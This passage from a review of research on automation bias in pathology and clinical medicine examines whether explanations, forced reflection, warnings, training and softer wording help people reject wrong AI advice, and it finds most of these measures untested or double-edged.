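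Much of the research on explanations in pathology has measured what people prefer. Evans, Retzlaff and colleagues (2022), in *The Explainability Paradox*, showed pathologists sample explanations of several kinds and used a questionnaire and interviews. The pathologists preferred simple visual explanations that matched how they reach a diagnosis, according to *Study on the Helpfulness of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2024). That preference could be a problem, because an explanation that resembles a pathologist's own reasoning may be convincing even when the conclusion is wrong. More recently, five pathologists in *HiGATE* rated a new kind of explanation 4.0 out of 5 for trust and a standard heatmap 2.4. A higher trust rating is an improvement only if people don't also trust wrong outputs more.

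In *High performance white blood cell classification using ensemble CNNs*, three blood pathologists rated heatmaps for both right and wrong predictions without knowing which were which, so the researchers could compare trust in the two. However, the study collected ratings of the heatmaps rather than diagnoses, and it had no comparison group without heatmaps.

In several experiments, pathologists saw explanations alongside wrong advice. Kiani's assistant had heat maps, Gu's had cards with four kinds of explanation, and Rosbach's had example cells and colored dots on every detected cell. But these features were available to everyone, so nobody knows whether the software would have misled more or fewer pathologists without them.

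Xu's experiment did compare explanations. The table shows the percentage-point change in the lay participants' accuracy at telling melanoma from a harmless mole.

| What came with the prediction | Software right | Software wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence only | +8.6 | −14.6 |
| Heatmap | +9.5 | −15.3 |
| Similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 |
| Written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 |

The explanations increased both the gain from correct suggestions and the loss from incorrect ones, and the loss stayed at about 1.6 to 1.7 times the gain throughout. They seem to have made people follow the software more, because explanations that helped people recognize errors would have increased the gain and reduced the loss. Written explanations gave the best overall result only because the software was right on ten of every 12 images.

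The similar images all carried the label that the software had predicted, so when the prediction was wrong, they illustrated the wrong answer. The written explanations came from a language model that had to explain another model's predictions. It rarely invented features, but it often cited ambiguous ones. For example, when the software classified a harmless mole as a melanoma, the language model cited the mismatch between the mole's two halves.

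The doctors' accuracy hardly changed after wrong advice, whatever explanation they saw, which Xu and colleagues attribute to expertise. But wrong advice could not have lowered their accuracy much, because even if all 153 had answered alone first, they would have had only about 44 right answers on the images with wrong advice (153 × 2.5 × 0.115). Medical students relied on the software more in the same task, which suggests that expertise helps. Still, the doctors' result is weak evidence about pathologists, who are usually right unaided.

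*AI Consilium* describes an experiment by Jabbour and colleagues in which clinicians became less accurate when the software's advice was systematically biased, and visual explanations did not remove the effect. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) summarizes the clinical research as showing that almost every type of explanation changes how much weight clinicians give advice, but does not necessarily help them tell correct advice from incorrect advice.

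In the review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, explanations had a positive effect on trust in 24 of the 33 studies that measured it. Only six studies measured safety, the outcome that matters here, and the results were positive in two, negative in two, mixed in one and neutral in one.

Explanations may be more useful for judging a model as a whole. *Study on the Helpfulness of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* describes an experiment in which significantly fewer people trusted a flawed model after an explanation exposed its bias. A laboratory choosing software could review a few hundred heatmaps to see whether they repeatedly highlight the wrong features, but a pathologist with one slide and one heatmap has much less evidence to go on.

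### Making people stop and think

People may not study explanations closely enough to benefit from them. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested designs meant to make people think more. The 199 participants, all online workers, looked at photographs of meals and replaced the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI suggested replacements and explained them, but in a quarter of the questions its suggestions were based on planted errors.

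In the plain version, workers saw the suggestion and explanation immediately, sometimes with a note about the AI's confidence. The forcing designs either made workers wait 30 seconds for the suggestion, showed it only if they clicked, or required them to answer first. The three forcing designs did not differ significantly from one another.

| Share who found the ingredient to replace | No AI | Plain explanation | Forcing designs |
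|---|---|---|---|
| Questions with a wrong suggestion | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| All questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |

When the suggestion was wrong, the forcing designs recovered a little under half of the accuracy that workers lost with the plain version. They also reduced the share of workers who followed the wrong suggestion from 64% to 48%. But accuracy over all questions barely changed, which suggests that workers lost some accuracy when the suggestion was right.

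The size of that loss can be estimated, since three quarters of the suggestions were right. If $c$ is accuracy on those questions, then

$$0.75c+0.25\times 0.08=0.56 \Rightarrow c\approx 72\%$$

$$0.75c+0.25\times 0.27=0.57 \Rightarrow c\approx 67\%$$

The forcing designs therefore raised accuracy by about 19 points when suggestions were wrong and lowered it by about 5 when they were right. At those rates, they would reduce overall accuracy if the software were wrong less than about 21% of the time. The 5-point loss is uncertain because it comes from rounded averages with standard errors of 2 to 3 points, but it supports the objection that these designs can also make people reject good advice. A hospital might accept the trade if the designs prevented missed cancers but led to unnecessary stains.

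Workers tended to handle wrong suggestions better when they used designs they liked and trusted less, so a hospital that asked its staff to choose a design might get a less protective one. People who enjoy demanding mental work benefited more on average.

Fogliato and colleagues suggest asking radiologists to write down their reasons when they disagree with an algorithm's confident output on a critical finding. They did not test this, and it could encourage radiologists to accept the output because that would be the quickest way to finish a case. Asking for reasons when they agree as well would avoid this but take more time.

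*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a 2026 trial, gave 72 physicians six written cases with advice from ChatGPT, which contained planted errors in three of them. Half of the physicians also saw a warning that showed the model's accuracy on a benchmark and a green-to-red accuracy rating for each piece of advice. Their diagnostic reasoning scored 7.6 percentage points higher than that of the other half (95% interval 1.4 to 13.9).

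This is the best result for a safeguard tested on doctors, but it may have little to do with reflection. The ratings came from three other language models, so the physicians who saw them were effectively getting a second opinion. If all the models made the same mistake, the traffic light would make the physician more likely to accept it. The overall score also combines cases with right and wrong advice, so it doesn't show whether the warnings made anyone reject good advice.

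### Training, and errors that outlast the software

Practice on cases with known errors could teach pathologists where a product fails. It would be most useful if the failures followed a pattern, such as mistaking dying cells for mitotic figures.

Recent trials don't show how well AI training protects physicians from automation bias. All 72 physicians in the warning trial had received such training, so there was no untrained group for comparison. Warnings still improved their scores, which suggests that training had not been enough. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a 2025 trial in Pakistan, also studied trained physicians, comparing wrong with error-free advice. That design can show whether trained physicians are still vulnerable, but not how much the training protected them. In pathology, Bellahsen-Harrar's participants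 had a tutorial and a written guide, again with no untrained comparison group.

Medical experience may matter more than instruction about AI. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, radiology residents chose the right management for 84% of breast imaging cases when the AI's risk estimate was right and 67% when it contained a planted error. Diagnostic accuracy fell significantly among early-stage residents but was stable among advanced residents. The advanced residents' better diagnostic skill could explain this, even if both groups treated the software the same way.

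An experiment on lay people suggests that users can also learn faulty software's mistakes by working with it. In *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, Vicente and Matute (2023) asked volunteers to classify simulated tissue samples made of dark and light cells. Half had to call a sample diseased if dark cells outnumbered light ones, and the other half used the opposite rule. The supposed AI was right on most samples but always wrong on one type, which had a 60 to 40 majority in one direction.

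In the second of three experiments, people with the AI misclassified 35% of these samples, compared with 6% for people working alone. After the researchers removed the AI, the first group still misclassified 18%, compared with 5% for the group that had worked alone. In the third experiment, the error rate fell only from 37% with the AI to 33% without it.

Vicente and Matute suggest that people may have needed time to return to careful work, or may have learned the wrong rule from the labels. Participants' answers on new samples with equal numbers of dark and light cells favor the second explanation. People who had used the AI classified more of these samples in the direction of its earlier mistakes, which inattention alone would be unlikely to cause.

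In the third experiment, working alone first did not protect participants against incorrect AI advice. Those who began without the AI got 7% of the critical samples wrong, then 37% once it was switched on. About four in five participants in this experiment said they had noticed errors in the AI's advice. However, 40 easy samples are a poor substitute for years of training, and practicing alone beforehand is different from committing to an answer on each case before seeing the AI's suggestion.

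If pathologists learn errors in the same way, a hospital could not undo the harm just by switching off a faulty product. This would also distort experiments in which some people use the software first and read alone later. Someone who repeated the software's mistake in the later reading would seem to have made it independently, so the misled rate would be too low. A washout period of two weeks or more might prevent this, but Vicente and Matute tested people immediately after removing the AI, so their study doesn't show whether it would.

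### What pathology writers recommended in 2026

Casu recommends five measures in The Pathologist, beginning with heatmaps and other explanations. Casu argues that pathologists are less likely to accept a recommendation passively when they can see the reasoning behind it. Explanations had the opposite effect on Xu's lay participants, and no experiment has shown that Casu's claim holds for pathologists. Casu is more cautious about recording a diagnosis before seeing the algorithm's output, calling it a plausible strategy, and that caution fits the evidence.

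In *The Most Important AI Skill?*, Chatzistamou (2026) recommends the same order for trainees, mainly because they need independent practice to develop diagnostic skill. This argument could hold even if the order doesn't prevent errors in individual cases, but nobody appears to have tested it by comparing pathologists trained with and without early access to software.

Casu also suggests labeling output "for review" instead of "confirmed". *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026), an experiment with clinicians treating sepsis, gives some reason to doubt this safeguard. The AI listed treatment plans only as options to consider, but when those options were poor, 17.8% of participants' choices still matched one of them, compared with 1.8% for unaided clinicians. Softer wording might do less harm than a firm recommendation, but it doesn't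 make wrong advice harmless.

Other recommendations concern what pathologists should know. Casu proposes practice on cases where the AI is demonstrably wrong, and a February 2026 article in *The Pathologist* advises students to treat AI output like a junior colleague's draft. *Digital pathology and artificial intelligence in breast and gynecologic oncology* recommends fact sheets listing a model's intended uses, performance and known limitations. These measures are sensible and inexpensive, but nobody has tested whether they protect pathologists against wrong advice. Meyer's study, the nearest pathology experiment on such information, included only correct advice. Gu's participants saw an on-screen warning to rely on their own judgment, but still abandoned about a quarter of their right answers when given wrong advice.

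Casu's last proposal is for hospitals to track when a person overturns the AI's decision or the reverse, and which decision was right. Such a record could show which kinds of error a product makes and which ones people accept, though it would not stop a pathologist from accepting a wrong suggestion today. It would have to include the pathologist's diagnosis from before the AI's output appeared.
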